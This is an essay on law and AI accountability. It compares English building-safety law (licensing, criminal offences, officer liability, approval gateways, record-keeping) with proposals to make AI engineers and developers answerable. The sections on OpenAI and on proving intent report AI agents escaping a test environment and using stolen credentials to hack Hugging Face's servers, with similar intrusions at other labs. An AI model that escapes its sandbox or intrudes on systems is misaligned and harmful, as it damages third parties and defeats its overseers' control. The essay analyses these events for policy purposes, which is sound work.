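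The licence would also give engineers a stronger basis for refusing an instruction. A hospital cannot make a doctor see twice as many patients if that would mean treating them negligently. Similarly, an AI engineer could refuse to skip a safety test that the profession required. The employer would probably pay for the engineer's malpractice insurance, which would give it a financial reason not to give such an instruction. An engineer who left could take the licence to a competitor or use it to attract investors to a new company.

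A right to refuse a task has little value if the employer can give the task to someone else. Licensing helps because the replacement would have to follow the same rules. It would help much less if the rules were vague, because a more compliant colleague could honestly say a test was unnecessary.

### Choi's doubts about treating AI as a profession

Bryan Choi, another American law professor, agrees that courts should examine how people build AI as well as how the finished system behaves. In earlier work, Choi argued that the law should treat an occupation as a profession if its members must rely on judgement because their field is inexact, if their decisions carry a high risk of harm, and if society depends on their service. Choi concluded that software developers met all three conditions.

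Choi (2024), in *AI Malpractice*, is less confident about the people who build AI models. Society did not yet depend on AI as it depended on ordinary software, so it could better tolerate a rule that discouraged some AI development. Developers of modern AI also use fairly similar methods, and experts may come to agree on what careful work involves. Developers exercise much of their personal judgement early, when they choose the learning method, its settings and the data, and even then they often reuse other people's choices.

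Choi therefore preferred strict liability for the near term, so that an injured person would not need to prove carelessness. Once AI became part of ordinary life, courts could judge engineers by customary practice where experts still disagreed, and by reasonable care where they agreed. Rebecca Crootof, who reviewed the article for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, also preferred strict liability for now. The argument from dependence is the weakest part of Choi's case, because it loses force each time a hospital or public service starts using AI routinely.

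*Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, September 2024) puts more emphasis on fault. The essay describes two ways the law could treat careless engineers. It could continue to treat them as ordinary employees, whose employer shares liability for their mistakes at work and has good reason to insure against them. A company might try to avoid this liability by giving jobs such as data cleaning to outside contractors. Alternatively, the law could treat engineers as professionals, who would need a kind of malpractice insurance that did not exist when the essay was published.

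Choi does not think professional status necessarily requires a licence, but Sharma expects American courts to refuse to apply the customary standard without one. Past rulings support Sharma's prediction. Tobey, in *Software Malpractice in the Age of AI* (2018), found that American courts had almost universally declined to hold software engineers to the standards of doctors or lawyers.

The customary standard could, however, protect a careless industry. A malpractice defendant can usually rely on common practice even if the whole industry takes too few precautions, though Choi points out that a defendant in an ordinary negligence case cannot. Doctors work for thousands of hospitals and practices, but only a handful of companies build frontier models, so the custom could be whatever those companies find convenient. Choi replies that courts could still punish obviously unacceptable practices,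 and that experts would have to describe the industry's custom in open court. A written minimum standard, set by a board the companies did not control, would be a better safeguard.

### Standards, entry barriers and work that moves abroad

A licensing board needs standards to enforce, and critics doubt that AI has any. In *Setting a Higher Bar*, Sharma (2023) replies that professions usually start with crude rules against the worst practices and refine them over time. Developers already know how to look for bias in training data and how to "red-team" a system (try to make it fail). In a later article, Sharma points to the American psychiatrists' diagnostic manual, which took thousands of experts six years of reviews, field tests and public comment.

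This reply is convincing for familiar mistakes. A board could reasonably punish an engineer who, for example, tested a medical model on the same patients used to train it and then advertised the results. The reply is less convincing for frontier models, because experts still disagree about how to measure many of the most serious risks. Choi notes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology concedes in its AI Risk Management Framework, the main American guidance, that there is no consensus on reliable measurement methods. A first code for AI engineers could cover known errors, concealed test results and work beyond a person's competence, but a board could not fairly punish someone for missing a danger that nobody knew how to test for.

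Licences can also keep capable people out and raise prices. Nearly a third of American workers are in licensed occupations, and Sharma accepts that some of the requirements are absurd. On average, cosmetologists need ten times as many days of training as emergency medical technicians. But Sharma argues that critics rely too heavily on such examples, and that even the critics accept licensing where customers cannot judge the quality of a service and mistakes endanger the public.

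Sharma would reduce the risk by giving at least half the seats on the board to people who do not practise AI engineering. The government would fund the board properly and could let a separate agency, such as the Federal Trade Commission, enforce its standards. Sharma also relies on a 2015 Supreme Court decision that allowed competition claims against state licensing boards, but this precedent may be of limited use because Sharma wants a federal board.

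Another way to keep the barrier low is to restrict particular tasks instead of a whole occupation, as the English system does. An AI law could require a licence only for people who certify safety tests or approve the release of a frontier model. Most engineers could then continue to work without one, just as bricklayers do not need to register as building inspectors. But unlicensed engineers would have no professional standing to refuse a bad instruction earlier in the project, when it is easiest to correct.

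Companies might respond to any licensing requirement by moving the work abroad. Choi accepts that a smaller supply of engineers raises concerns about global competition, and suggests that people already in the field could qualify through their degrees. This would limit the shortage at home, but a company could still move a team to a country with no licence. The single federal licence Sharma proposes would stop companies from choosing the most lenient American state, but not from moving the work abroad.

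Licensing is easier to enforce for building inspectors, who must visit the building, than for AI developers, who can train a model in one country and sell access to it in another. The best response is probably to require a licensed person to approve any frontier model offered in the country, wherever its engineers work. That could work for a paid service with customers and a local office, but it would not work well for open-weight models, which people can download from anywhere.

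### The software engineering exam that few people took

The United States has already tried a professional licence for software engineers. In 2013 NCEES, the council that writes the country's engineering licence exams, introduced a software engineering exam. Its first five sittings attracted only 81 candidates in total. In April 2017, 15 people took it for the first time, compared with 317 for chemical engineering and 55 for naval architecture and marine engineering, according to the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE, 2018). NCEES discontinued the exam after April 2019.

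Tim Miller, who ran exam services at NCEES, told NSPE that it was hard to attract candidates when state licensing boards were not regulating the field. Candidates also had to pass a general exam in the fundamentals of engineering before the licensing exam, and IEEE-USA, a professional body for American engineers, noted that many competent software engineers lacked the background for it.

The episode is good evidence that software engineers will not seek a licence they don't need. It is much weaker evidence against a compulsory licence, like the registration English inspectors need to work. It also casts doubt on Sharma's hope that a licence would help engineers attract clients and investors, because more than a few dozen people would probably have tried to get the software licence if the market had valued it highly. An AI exam would also need its own syllabus, because one borrowed from older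 branches of engineering could exclude capable people without testing what matters.

### What a professional duty would have changed at OpenAI

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, an independent non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. In early October, news emerged that OpenAI had dismissed three of its safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

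OpenAI said it dismissed the researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). Some of the material may have gone to an outside AI safety organisation, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026). On 9 October the company described a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

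Chan (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that the researchers disputed this in online posts and a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working on OpenAI's commitments to keep AI systems possible to monitor, and according to the letter he had removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believed the company had dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. The researchers also feared the affair would discourage former colleagues from disagreeing openly. OpenAI did not give a more specific reason, so an outsider cannot tell which account is correct.

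A professional code would still have limited what the researchers could share. English building inspectors, too, must keep clients' information confidential, but their code lists exceptions, including disclosures authorised by law and reports of breaches of building control regulations. A similar code for AI could specify what a safety researcher may tell an outside evaluator. Disputes about disclosure would then be about a public rule instead of a company's internal policy. Sharma would go further and require companies to share information about serious risks, on the principle that basic public safety should not be a competitive advantage.

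The effect of a reporting duty would still depend on who receives the reports. An English inspector reports misconduct to the regulator and dangerous work to a building control authority, both of which have legal powers. METR was an outside organisation working at OpenAI's invitation, so a duty to report dangers to a regulator would not have covered the researchers' conversations with METR unless the law also recognised independent evaluators.

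An independent panel could have examined the material in private and published its reasons. If it had accepted the researchers' account, they could have shown the decision to future employers, but they might have lost their licences as well as their jobs if it had accepted OpenAI's. A company could also use the threat of a complaint to silence someone, so the panel would need to dismiss weak cases quickly.

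Even a favourable ruling would not have given the researchers their jobs back, because the English panel can discipline an inspector or a private building control firm but cannot order reinstatement. Researchers in this position would need employment protection as well as a professional duty, and California's whistleblower law would help only if it covered their disclosures. A stronger AI law could require a developer to notify the regulator whenever it dismissed a licensed safety researcher and allow the regulator to see the evidence before the developer released its next model.

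## The criminal offences and how they reach a person

A disciplinary panel can end an inspector's career, but it has no power over the directors, contractors and landlords who make most of the decisions about a building. English law holds them to account mainly through the criminal courts. Some offences apply directly to whoever breaks the rule, whether a company or a person. Separate provisions let prosecutors charge a senior person for an offence the company committed.

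### The four main offences

All four offences carry a maximum sentence in the Crown Court of two years in prison, an unlimited fine, or both. Magistrates can hear less serious cases, with a lower limit on prison terms.

Anyone who contravenes the building regulations commits an offence under section 35 of the Building Act 1984. The *Building Safety Act 2022* rewrote that section, which previously allowed only a fine. The new version has applied fully in England since October 2023 and in Wales since July 2026. If the breach continues after conviction, the court can add a fine of up to £200 a day.

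Section 35 does not mention intention or carelessness, and in *New provisions for higher-risk residential buildings now in force* (2023), the law firm Browne Jacobson expected courts to treat it as a strict liability offence. That reading is convincing for contractors, who must ensure that their work complies. A contractor who fits the wrong fire barriers could be guilty even if the mistake was honest. Designers only have to take all reasonable steps towards a compliant design, so a case against a designer would still depend on whether they had been careful enough.

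The regulations can create defences to particular breaches. The Department for Levelling Up, Housing and Communities planned two for the duty to report dangerous events during construction. The first would protect a principal contractor or principal designer who did not know about an event despite taking all reasonable steps to make sure they would hear of it. The second would protect either of them if they reasonably believed the other had already reported it.

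The second offence is ignoring a notice. An authority can serve a compliance notice, which sets a deadline for putting things right, on anyone who is breaking the regulations or is likely to. It can issue a stop notice, which halts the work, if somebody has ignored a compliance notice, if the finished building would put people at risk of serious harm, or if a higher-risk project has gone ahead without a required approval. Before the 2022 Act, authorities had no power to stop defective work from continuing. The recipient of either notice can appeal to a tribunal. An appeal suspends a compliance notice, but a stop notice stays in force unless the tribunal suspends it.

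Section 24 of the 2022 Act, in *Part 2 The regulator and its functions*, makes it an offence to give the regulator false or misleading information in an application or a document the law requires, or to avoid enforcement. The prosecution must prove that the person knew the information was false or misleading, or was reckless about it. Recklessness broadly means seeing a risk and unreasonably taking it. The two-year maximum also applies to this offence, according to Falcon Chambers' *Building Safety Act Key Provisions*.

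The last offence concerns occupied buildings. Under section 101 of the *Building Safety Act 2022*, an accountable person is guilty if they breach a safety duty without reasonable excuse and the breach puts at least one person at significant risk of death or serious injury. Nobody has to be hurt, so a landlord who knows that a tower's fire doors do not close and leaves them that way could be guilty even if there is never a fire. For a less dangerous breach, the regulator can serve a compliance notice, and ignoring it without reasonable excuse is an offence.

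| Offence | Who can commit it | What the prosecution must prove | Defence or safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaching the building regulations | Anyone with a duty under them | The breach | Only where the regulations provide one |
| Ignoring a notice during building work | Whoever received the notice | The failure to obey it | Appeal to a tribunal |
| Misleading the regulator | Anyone | False or misleading information, and knowledge or recklessness | An honest mistake is not an offence |
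| Endangering people in an occupied higher-risk building | An accountable person | A breach of duty and a significant risk of death or serious injury | Reasonable excuse |

Two years in prison is a modest maximum for putting a whole tower at risk. If somebody dies, prosecutors can also consider manslaughter, which has a much higher maximum. Any charges over Grenfell Tower would have to use older law, such as manslaughter, because the new offences do not apply to events in 2017.

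### Offences a person commits directly

A self-employed builder can breach the building regulations, and an individual who owns the common parts of a tower can endanger its residents. The law treats both the builder and the owner as it would a company.

Employees of any rank can also commit some offences directly. A junior engineer who sends the regulator a fire test report they know is false is guilty under section 24. Obstructing one of the regulator's authorised officers is also an offence.

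An employee's liability is less clear when they contribute to defective work without lying to anyone. The general duties in the building regulations extend to individuals, so a prosecutor could argue that both a salaried engineer and the employer broke them. An employee who knowingly helps the company commit an offence can also face a charge as an accomplice. Both charges depend on what the employee did, and a prosecutor might prefer to charge the company because its breach is easier to prove.

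### When an officer answers for the company's offence

Two sections with the same wording can make company officers liable for the company's offences. Section 161 of the *Building Safety Act 2022* covers the offence of misleading the regulator and the offences an accountable person can commit. Section 112A of the Building Act 1984, inserted by Part 3 of the 2022 Act, covers breaches of the building regulations and of notices during construction. If a company commits one of these offences with the consent or connivance of a "director, manager, secretary or other similar officer", or through that person's neglect, the officer is guilty too. The rule also covers partners in a partnership and people who act as officers without a proper appointment.

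The prosecution has to prove that the company committed an offence, but it can charge the officer alone. The Department for Levelling Up, Housing and Communities reasoned that a company acts only through its people, so its offence probably involves a personal failure by someone who makes critical decisions.

The government copied the wording from section 37 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974. The 2022 Act does not define consent, connivance or neglect, and the law firm DAC Beachcroft recommends the case law on the 1974 Act as a guide. Courts have also interpreted similar clauses in other laws.

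An officer consents by agreeing to the company's conduct while knowing the facts that make it an offence. In *Attorney General's Reference (No 1 of 1995)*, a company had accepted deposits from the public without the authorisation banking law required. The Court of Appeal held that directors who knew the facts and agreed to the deposit-taking could be guilty even if they did not know the company needed authorisation.

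In *Huckerby v Elliott* (1970), a case about unlicensed gaming premises, the High Court approved a description of connivance as knowing what is going on and letting it continue without saying anything. The director in that case was accused of neglect, and the court cleared her. It accepted that directors can normally leave a task to a colleague unless they have reason to distrust that person.

Neglect does not require knowledge of the offence. In *Armour v Skeen* (1977), a Scottish council worker fell to his death while repainting a bridge. The court upheld the conviction of the council's director of roads, who had not drawn up a proper safety policy for the department's work. In *R v P* (2007), the Court of Appeal held that an officer can be guilty of neglect if the circumstances should have prompted them to check. *Armour v Skeen* is also relevant to council housing because it shows that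 senior officials of a public body can be officers for this purpose.

Neglect therefore makes an officer's position riskier than the wording of section 24 suggests. Kingsley Napley's *Director Liability under the Building Safety Act 2022 (UK)* (2025) warns that directors may be liable for false information if they ought to have known it was false. A director who personally submits the information commits the offence only if they knew it was false or were reckless. But if the company is guilty because someone else there knew, a director who carelessly failed to check may be liable through neglect.

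### Who counts as an officer

The leading case is *R v Boal* (1992). Fire officers found serious breaches at Foyles, a large London bookshop, while the general manager was on holiday and the assistant general manager was in charge. The assistant pleaded guilty under a similar officer clause in the fire safety law of the time, but the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction. It held that a "manager" under such a clause must have the power and responsibility to decide the company's policy and strategy, and that running the shop from day to day was not enough.

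A person's job title therefore does not determine whether they are an officer. Someone with no seat on the board may be an officer if they help decide how the whole company operates, and someone with the title "site manager" may not be one.

Section 161 makes an exception for unpaid directors of resident-run blocks, as the government proposed in 2022. The exception covers only the accountable person's offences, so an unpaid director who agrees to mislead the regulator can still be charged.

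As of October 2025, Kingsley Napley knew of no prosecution under section 161, although it expected enforcement to increase. It is therefore uncertain how strictly courts will judge a director's neglect of building safety.

### A director, a project manager and a staff engineer

Suppose a company is the principal contractor for a 12-storey block of flats. Its staff engineer approves a cheap fire barrier for the outside walls that does not meet the regulations. An inspector spots the problem, and the Building Safety Regulator sends the company a notice giving it four weeks to replace the barriers. The project manager asks head office for the money. The operations director reads the notice and refuses, and workers cover the barriers with cladding.

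The company has breached the building regulations and ignored a compliance notice. The operations director knew about the notice and decided not to obey it, which counts as consent. Under section 112A, the director could go to prison for up to two years.

If another director had learned of the refusal and kept quiet despite having the power to overrule it, the prosecution could allege connivance by that director. If the operations director had been responsible for dealing with the regulator but had never opened its letters, the prosecution could allege neglect.

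The project manager runs one site and does not set company policy, so after *Boal* the manager is probably not an officer. But a manager who tells the regulator that workers have replaced the barriers, knowing that they have not, commits a direct offence under section 24.

The staff engineer made the original mistake but is even less likely to count as an officer. A prosecutor might try to use the general duties in the regulations against the engineer, but could not use section 112A. If the engineer had later realised the mistake and emailed the director a warning, the email would be useful evidence that the director knew of the danger.

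### What this means for named AI engineers

An AI law that copied section 161 would cover a developer's chief executive, and probably a head of research who helped set company policy. It would usually not cover the engineer who trained the model. It could also exclude a release manager whom the company had designated to manage safety, unless that person had real power over the company's decisions. A plan to hold named engineers criminally liable would therefore need to give them duties of their own.

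Section 7 of the Health and Safety at Work Act already makes it a crime for any employee in Britain to fail to take reasonable care for the safety of people their work may affect. Copying this rule for frontier AI would be risky, because experts disagree about what reasonable care involves. A narrower offence, such as knowingly falsifying a safety test, would give engineers much clearer warning of what is a crime.

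Concentrating on officers is fairer in cases like the one above, where the engineer chose the wrong barrier but only the director could pay to replace it. An engineer at an AI company may also find a dangerous fault and have no power to delay the release.

### Proving intent when an AI agent breaks in

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, and a person who did the same would probably face prosecution. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing on 30 September that the published accounts of the incident "would read like a criminal indictment" if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee".

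The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, does not clearly cover the incident. Johnson (2026) explains in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to break in. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, would not rely on the current law to bring charges over such hacks.

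Ohm told the senators that the need to prove intent could limit the use of hacking laws, because legislators wrote that standard for human perpetrators (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026). Ohm recommended strict liability for the civil courts.

Elimu Kajunju, a privacy and cybersecurity lawyer, told Johnson that only the first company to have such an incident could say it did not know its agents were capable of this. By then, Anthropic had reviewed its own tests after the Hugging Face attack and found three intrusions it had not noticed, and Meta had disclosed a similar incident.

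Kajunju's argument is strong evidence that the companies knew of a general risk. It is weaker as proof of hacking under the present law, because knowing that agents sometimes escape is different from knowing that a particular agent is entering somebody else's server. It would be much stronger for an offence based on recklessness or neglect.

### Whose acts make a company guilty

Besides the difficulty of intent, courts need a rule for deciding whose act and state of mind count as the company's, because a company has no mind of its own. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) compares the American and English rules.

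In the United States, a company is responsible for a crime that an employee commits within the scope of the job and for the company's benefit. If an engineer at an AI developer hacked a competitor to steal its training data for the employer, the developer could be guilty even if its executives knew nothing about it.

The English test is narrower. A senior manager must have committed the offence while acting within the scope of their authority. Hacking by an ordinary engineer would not meet this test, but hacking by a research director might. It is still wider than the older English test, which required the offender to be the company's "directing mind and will", usually someone at or near board level.

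An AI agent is neither an employee nor a senior manager, and the law does not recognise it as having a guilty mind. A court could examine the intentions of the employees who started OpenAI's test, but they neither carried out the attack on Hugging Face nor decided on it. The prosecution would therefore be unable to show that either the agent or those employees had committed the act with a guilty mind.

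Mihailis Diamantis, a legal scholar, has proposed treating an AI system as an employee of the company that controls it and benefits from it. Slabe calls this an elegant repair but objects that a company with excellent safeguards would be as guilty as one with none, and that courts would have to infer a state of mind from a pattern of harmful conduct. Finding such a pattern could also require a complex and expensive investigation.

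Slabe would create a new offence instead, based on an English law that punishes large organisations for failing to prevent fraud. The prosecution would have to prove that an AI system caused harm above a set threshold and that the defendant had developed and deployed it. Using a system inside the company would count as deployment, so the offence would cover a test like OpenAI's. The company could avoid conviction by proving that it had taken reasonable precautions.

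Nobody would have to prove what an AI agent intended, and the trial would be about the quality of the company's safeguards. Making the company prove what precautions it took is sensible because it holds the records. But only the company could be convicted of the offence. To convict an executive too, lawmakers would have to add a provision like section 161.

American law has sometimes reached executives more directly. The Supreme Court upheld a senior officer's conviction in *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943) and *United States v. Park* (1975). Employees had committed the violations, and the prosecution did not have to prove that the officer took part or knew. This standard is stricter than English neglect, though an officer who was powerless to prevent the violation had a defence. However, Slabe notes that the Court has largely limited strict criminal liability to regulatory and public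 welfare offences with modest penalties, so these cases are a weak basis for sending an AI executive to prison for years.

### The AI Agent Accountability Act

On 1 October 2026 two American senators, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy, announced a bill to close the gap in hacking law. According to a Taiwanese news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), the bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to make the operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable, and the US Attorney General and state attorneys general could bring cases.

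To convict a developer, prosecutors would have to prove that it failed to put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place, and that it knew or should have known its agent was capable of hacking. The second element would be easy to prove against developers of frontier models, since they routinely test their models' hacking skills. The main dispute in most trials would therefore be whether the safeguards were reasonable. That would be especially hard to decide for an open-weight model, because users can remove the safeguards after downloading it.

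The test for operators is less clear. According to 葉, an operator would be liable for knowing that an agent would "recklessly" cause damage or loss by hacking. Roll Call, reporting on Hawley's plan before the announcement, described liability for users who deploy an agent recklessly. The difference could decide a case in which the owner of a small travel agency tells an agent to get a rival's prices by any means, and it breaks into the rival's database. The owner has arguably been reckless, but may not have known that the agent would hack.

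Under either version, prosecutors would not have to prove that a person intended the particular break-in. The rule for developers goes furthest, because "should have known" covers carelessness. Congress would create a serious crime that a company could commit without meaning any harm, so a precise definition of reasonable safeguards matters more.

Murphy said that executives as well as companies should face punishment, and that executives might go to prison. The reported terms, however, apply to operators and developers and include no clause on company officers. An executive might personally qualify as an operator, for example by directing an agent's work, or might join a conspiracy to hack. But without an officer clause, it would be difficult to charge a chief executive who merely failed to supervise the safety team. Murphy's statement is therefore poor evidence that the bill would send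 executives to prison for neglect.

Reports also disagreed about how far the bill had progressed. The senators' press release, carried by Targeted News Service, said they had announced it. *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* (LaCasse) reported plans to introduce it, while *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported that the senators had already introduced it. Either way, it was only a proposal in early October. If Congress does not pass it before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

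### Civil penalties in the SAFE AI Act outline

Three members of the House of Representatives, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, took a different approach on 19 November 2026, when they published an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act, or SAFE AI Act. According to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the Act would require frontier developers to have safety frameworks and report incidents. The government could also use emergency powers to stop a model that posed a serious and immediate danger, and states could adopt stronger rules.

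The announcement describes civil penalties for violations but does not mention criminal ones. Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking advice on the text, so this could change. As announced, the plan would avoid most of the problems with intent and attribution, because a regulator could penalise a company for failing to report an incident without proving that anyone had a guilty mind. But it would put less pressure on individuals. A director in England who ignores an order to stop dangerous building work may go to prison, but a civil penalty on an AI company might cost the responsible executive nothing.

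The two American proposals also differ in what triggers them. The Hawley-Murphy bill concerns hacking damage, so it would do little about a model that gave dangerous medical advice. The SAFE AI Act would impose duties before any harm occurred, as English building law does.

Congress could combine the two approaches by attaching an English-style officer clause to specific safety duties. For example, a law could require developers to isolate AI agents from the internet during dangerous tests and make failure to do so an offence. If agents escaped through an open connection, the prosecution would need to prove only that the company had not isolated them. An executive would be guilty only if they had agreed to the breach, knowingly let it happen or neglected to prevent it.

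Kajunju's point about repeated incidents would then matter much more. After one escape, an executive in charge of testing would have an obvious reason to check the next test environment, and failing to check could amount to neglect. The officer clause would not normally cover the engineer who had left the connection open, unless the law also gave engineers a duty of their own.

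## Approval points and records that tie a decision to a person

To convict a director of consenting to an offence, a prosecutor has to show what the director knew and when. This was easy in the case of the faulty fire barriers, because the regulator had sent a dated notice and the director had read it. Many bad decisions leave no such record unless the law requires one. English law stops projects on higher-risk buildings at approval points called gateways, and requires dated records of what happens between them.

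### The three gateways

Gateway one comes at the planning stage. Anyone who wants permission to build a tower sends the local planning authority a fire statement, which covers matters such as how fire engines will reach the building. The authority consults the Building Safety Regulator before it decides.

Under *The Building (Higher-Risk Buildings Procedures) (England) Regulations 2023*, gateway two comes before construction. The client sends the regulator detailed plans, a fire and emergency file, and a statement of how the design complies with the building regulations. The client also explains how it will manage construction, control changes and report dangers, and makes a declaration about the competence of the firms it has appointed.

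The regulator usually consults the fire service. It must then approve the application unless the application is incomplete, is too vague to judge, or shows that the building or the project's procedures would break the rules. It must give reasons for a rejection. It can instead approve the project with conditions if the client consents in writing. For example, it might require work to stop at the fifth floor until it has approved the drawings for the smoke vents.

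At gateway three, when the building is finished, the client applies for a completion certificate, and the regulator must inspect the building before deciding. The certificate is evidence, but not conclusive evidence, that the work complies, so an investigator can still prove otherwise. To let people move into the lower floors while work continues above, the client first needs a partial certificate for those floors.

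| Decision | Who signs | Regulator's time limit | What must wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| New higher-risk building (gateway two) | Client | 12 weeks | Construction |
| Work on an existing one (gateway two) | Client | 8 weeks | The work, except urgent repairs and some minor jobs |
| Major change during construction | Client | 6 weeks | The change |
| Completion (gateway three) | Client, principal designer, principal contractor and whoever receives the safety records | 8 weeks | Occupation |

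### What the signatures prove

At gateway three, the client signs a statement that, to the best of its knowledge, the finished building complies. The principal designer and principal contractor each sign a declaration that gives the dates of their appointment and states that they fulfilled their duties. If one of them will not sign, the client has to explain why. A firm that leaves before the project ends must, if the client asks, either certify that it fulfilled its duties or say which ones it could not fulfil and why.

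These declarations make it difficult for a firm to claim afterwards that somebody else was in charge, but they are less good at identifying a person. When the client is a company, someone has to sign for it, but the regulations do not say how senior the signatory must be, so a junior project coordinator could sign for a board that never read the file. Banks, by contrast, must give their regulators a statement of each senior manager's responsibilities.

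### Changes during construction

Approval of a design would mean little if the contractor could then build something else, so the regulations control changes, with stricter rules for more important ones. Suppose a contractor wants to use a different lining board inside the flats. If the new board meets the specification in the approved documents, the project team only has to record the change. If it falls outside the specification but has the same fire classification or better, the client must notify the regulator before the work goes ahead. If the classification is worse, the change is "major", and the client must apply for the regulator's approval and receive it before the work goes ahead. Changes to the structural design, the outside walls or the number of staircases are also major.

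The principal contractor keeps a log of all these changes. Each entry gives the name of the individual who recorded the change, the reason for it, and an explanation of why the building will still comply. It also lists the name and occupation of everyone whose advice the team sought, with a summary of what they said.

The list of advisers is the most useful part of the log for AI development, because it can show a court who warned against a decision. But the list won't include an engineer who wasn't consulted. The log also names the person who recorded the change, who may not have made the decision.

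### The golden thread

The change log is part of the golden thread, the legal term for the digital safety record kept throughout a higher-risk building's life. During construction, the client must keep this record accurate, secure and up to date. It includes the approved plans, the evidence of compliance, the change records and earlier versions of each document. Every alteration must show who made it and on what date.

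When the work ends, the client hands the main records to the accountable person, who must confirm that they can open the files and that the information is sufficient to run the building. Savage explains that the records are meant to help other people understand the building and keep it safe. A contractor who replaces a fire door in 15 years should be able to look up what the wall around it is made of. The golden thread also helps investigators, because anyone who alters a document leaves their name on the new version.

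### Reporting dangers before anyone is hurt

The principal designer and principal contractor must set up a system through which designers, contractors and regular visitors to the site can report serious dangers. When either learns of one, it must notify the regulator by the quickest practicable means and send a written report within ten days. The duty covers any structural or fire safety problem that would be likely to put a significant number of people at risk of death or serious injury if nobody fixed it. This can include an error in a drawing, even before construction begins.

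A prosecutor generally cannot use the report as evidence against whoever made it, except on certain charges, such as misleading the regulator or breaking the reporting duty itself. This protection encourages people to report candidly but does not excuse them if they fail to report.

The government had planned two defences for firms that fail to report a danger, but the regulations contain only one, for a firm that reasonably believed the other firm had already reported it. A firm that is unaware of a danger needs no defence, because its duty to report begins when it becomes aware. That could reward firms for not looking, so the regulations also require both firms to inspect for such dangers at an appropriate frequency.

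### How long approval takes

The regulator and the client can agree in writing to extend any of the time limits, and most approvals have taken far longer than the basic limit. The median time to approve a new building fell from 43 weeks in summer 2025 to 22 weeks a year later, according to Specification Online's *Building control approvals at 82% as BSR continues to streamline assessments* (2026). The table combines the Building Safety Regulator's (2026) figures for April to June with those in its later *Building control approval application data* (2026).

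| Gateway two application | Legal limit | Median, April to June 2026 | Median, 12 weeks to 1 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New buildings and conversions | 12 weeks | 22 weeks | 20 weeks |
| Repairs to outside walls | 8 weeks | 35 weeks | 32 weeks |
| Internal refurbishment | 8 weeks | 28 weeks | 30 weeks |

Gateway three has also been slow, with a median of 21 weeks in the autumn. Of the refurbishment projects decided by June, the fastest took eight weeks, the legal limit. No new building that had passed gateway two had reached its final assessment by November, so the full sequence remains untested on a new tower.

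The regulator attributes part of the delay to applicants. Well-prepared applications move about 50% faster than poor ones, and slow replies to the regulator's questions add more time. Between April and June 2026, 299 applications for internal work were invalid or withdrawn, and 237 reached a decision. The approval rate for that period excluded the invalid and withdrawn applications. The 92% approval rate reported in November therefore probably overstates how often an application succeeds at the first attempt.

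Approvals also depend on staffing. By June the regulator had used 152 of its own staff on applications and 493 people from other organisations, mostly building inspectors, structural engineers and fire professionals. Applications for higher-risk buildings then rose from 17 in July to 64 in September, as applicants rushed to apply before a new levy on housebuilding took effect on 1 October.

The regulator set up an Innovation Unit in August 2025, which brings specialists together to assess new buildings. It also began sending applications to outside suppliers in batches. Glover reports in *Building Safety Regulator reports strong Gateway 2 approval numbers* that suppliers take a median of four weeks to return a full assessment. A separate plan for outside walls followed in April 2026, and guidance on the detail applicants must provide came out in June. Approval has become much faster for new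 buildings, where the changes began, which suggests that the changes worked. Better applications may explain some of the improvement, and the published figures do not separate their effect from that of the regulator's changes.

Slow approval can be dangerous. In November 2025 decisions on repairs took 44 weeks, and the regulator approved only 32% of applications, while residents kept living in buildings whose walls needed repair. An AI regulator could cause similar harm if a developer had to wait for permission to correct a model that was giving dangerous medical advice. The building regulations sensibly let a client carry out an emergency repair first, tell the regulator as soon as reasonably practicable, and apply for a certificate afterwards.

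### Who approves an AI release

American developers decide for themselves when a model is ready, and their safety frameworks describe how. OpenAI's April 2025 framework gave the final decision to the chief executive, or a person the chief executive designated, after advice from an internal safety group. Anthropic's 2025 policy gave it to the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" together. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework relied on internal governance councils. Companies revise these documents often, so the current arrangements may differ.

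None of those frameworks required the person who approved a release to sign a public statement. Developers also publish reports, often called system cards, that describe a model's tests and results in detail, but these normally appear in the company's name. An outsider may be able to work out which executive was supposed to decide, but not what that executive had read or whether anyone objected.

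The federal government offers to review the most capable models under an order President Trump signed in June 2026. Developers can give national security agencies early access, but the review is voluntary and officials cannot approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). Semafor found that leading companies had not seen the details on the day officials were due to brief them. In September a group of advocates asked the president to publish the framework (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). A building client, by contrast, can read the grounds on which the regulator may reject an application.

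### What California requires developers to publish and report

California's SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish a report on each new or substantially modified frontier model by the time of release, in addition to its general safety framework. The report summarises the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators in them. No official has to approve the report before the developer releases the model.

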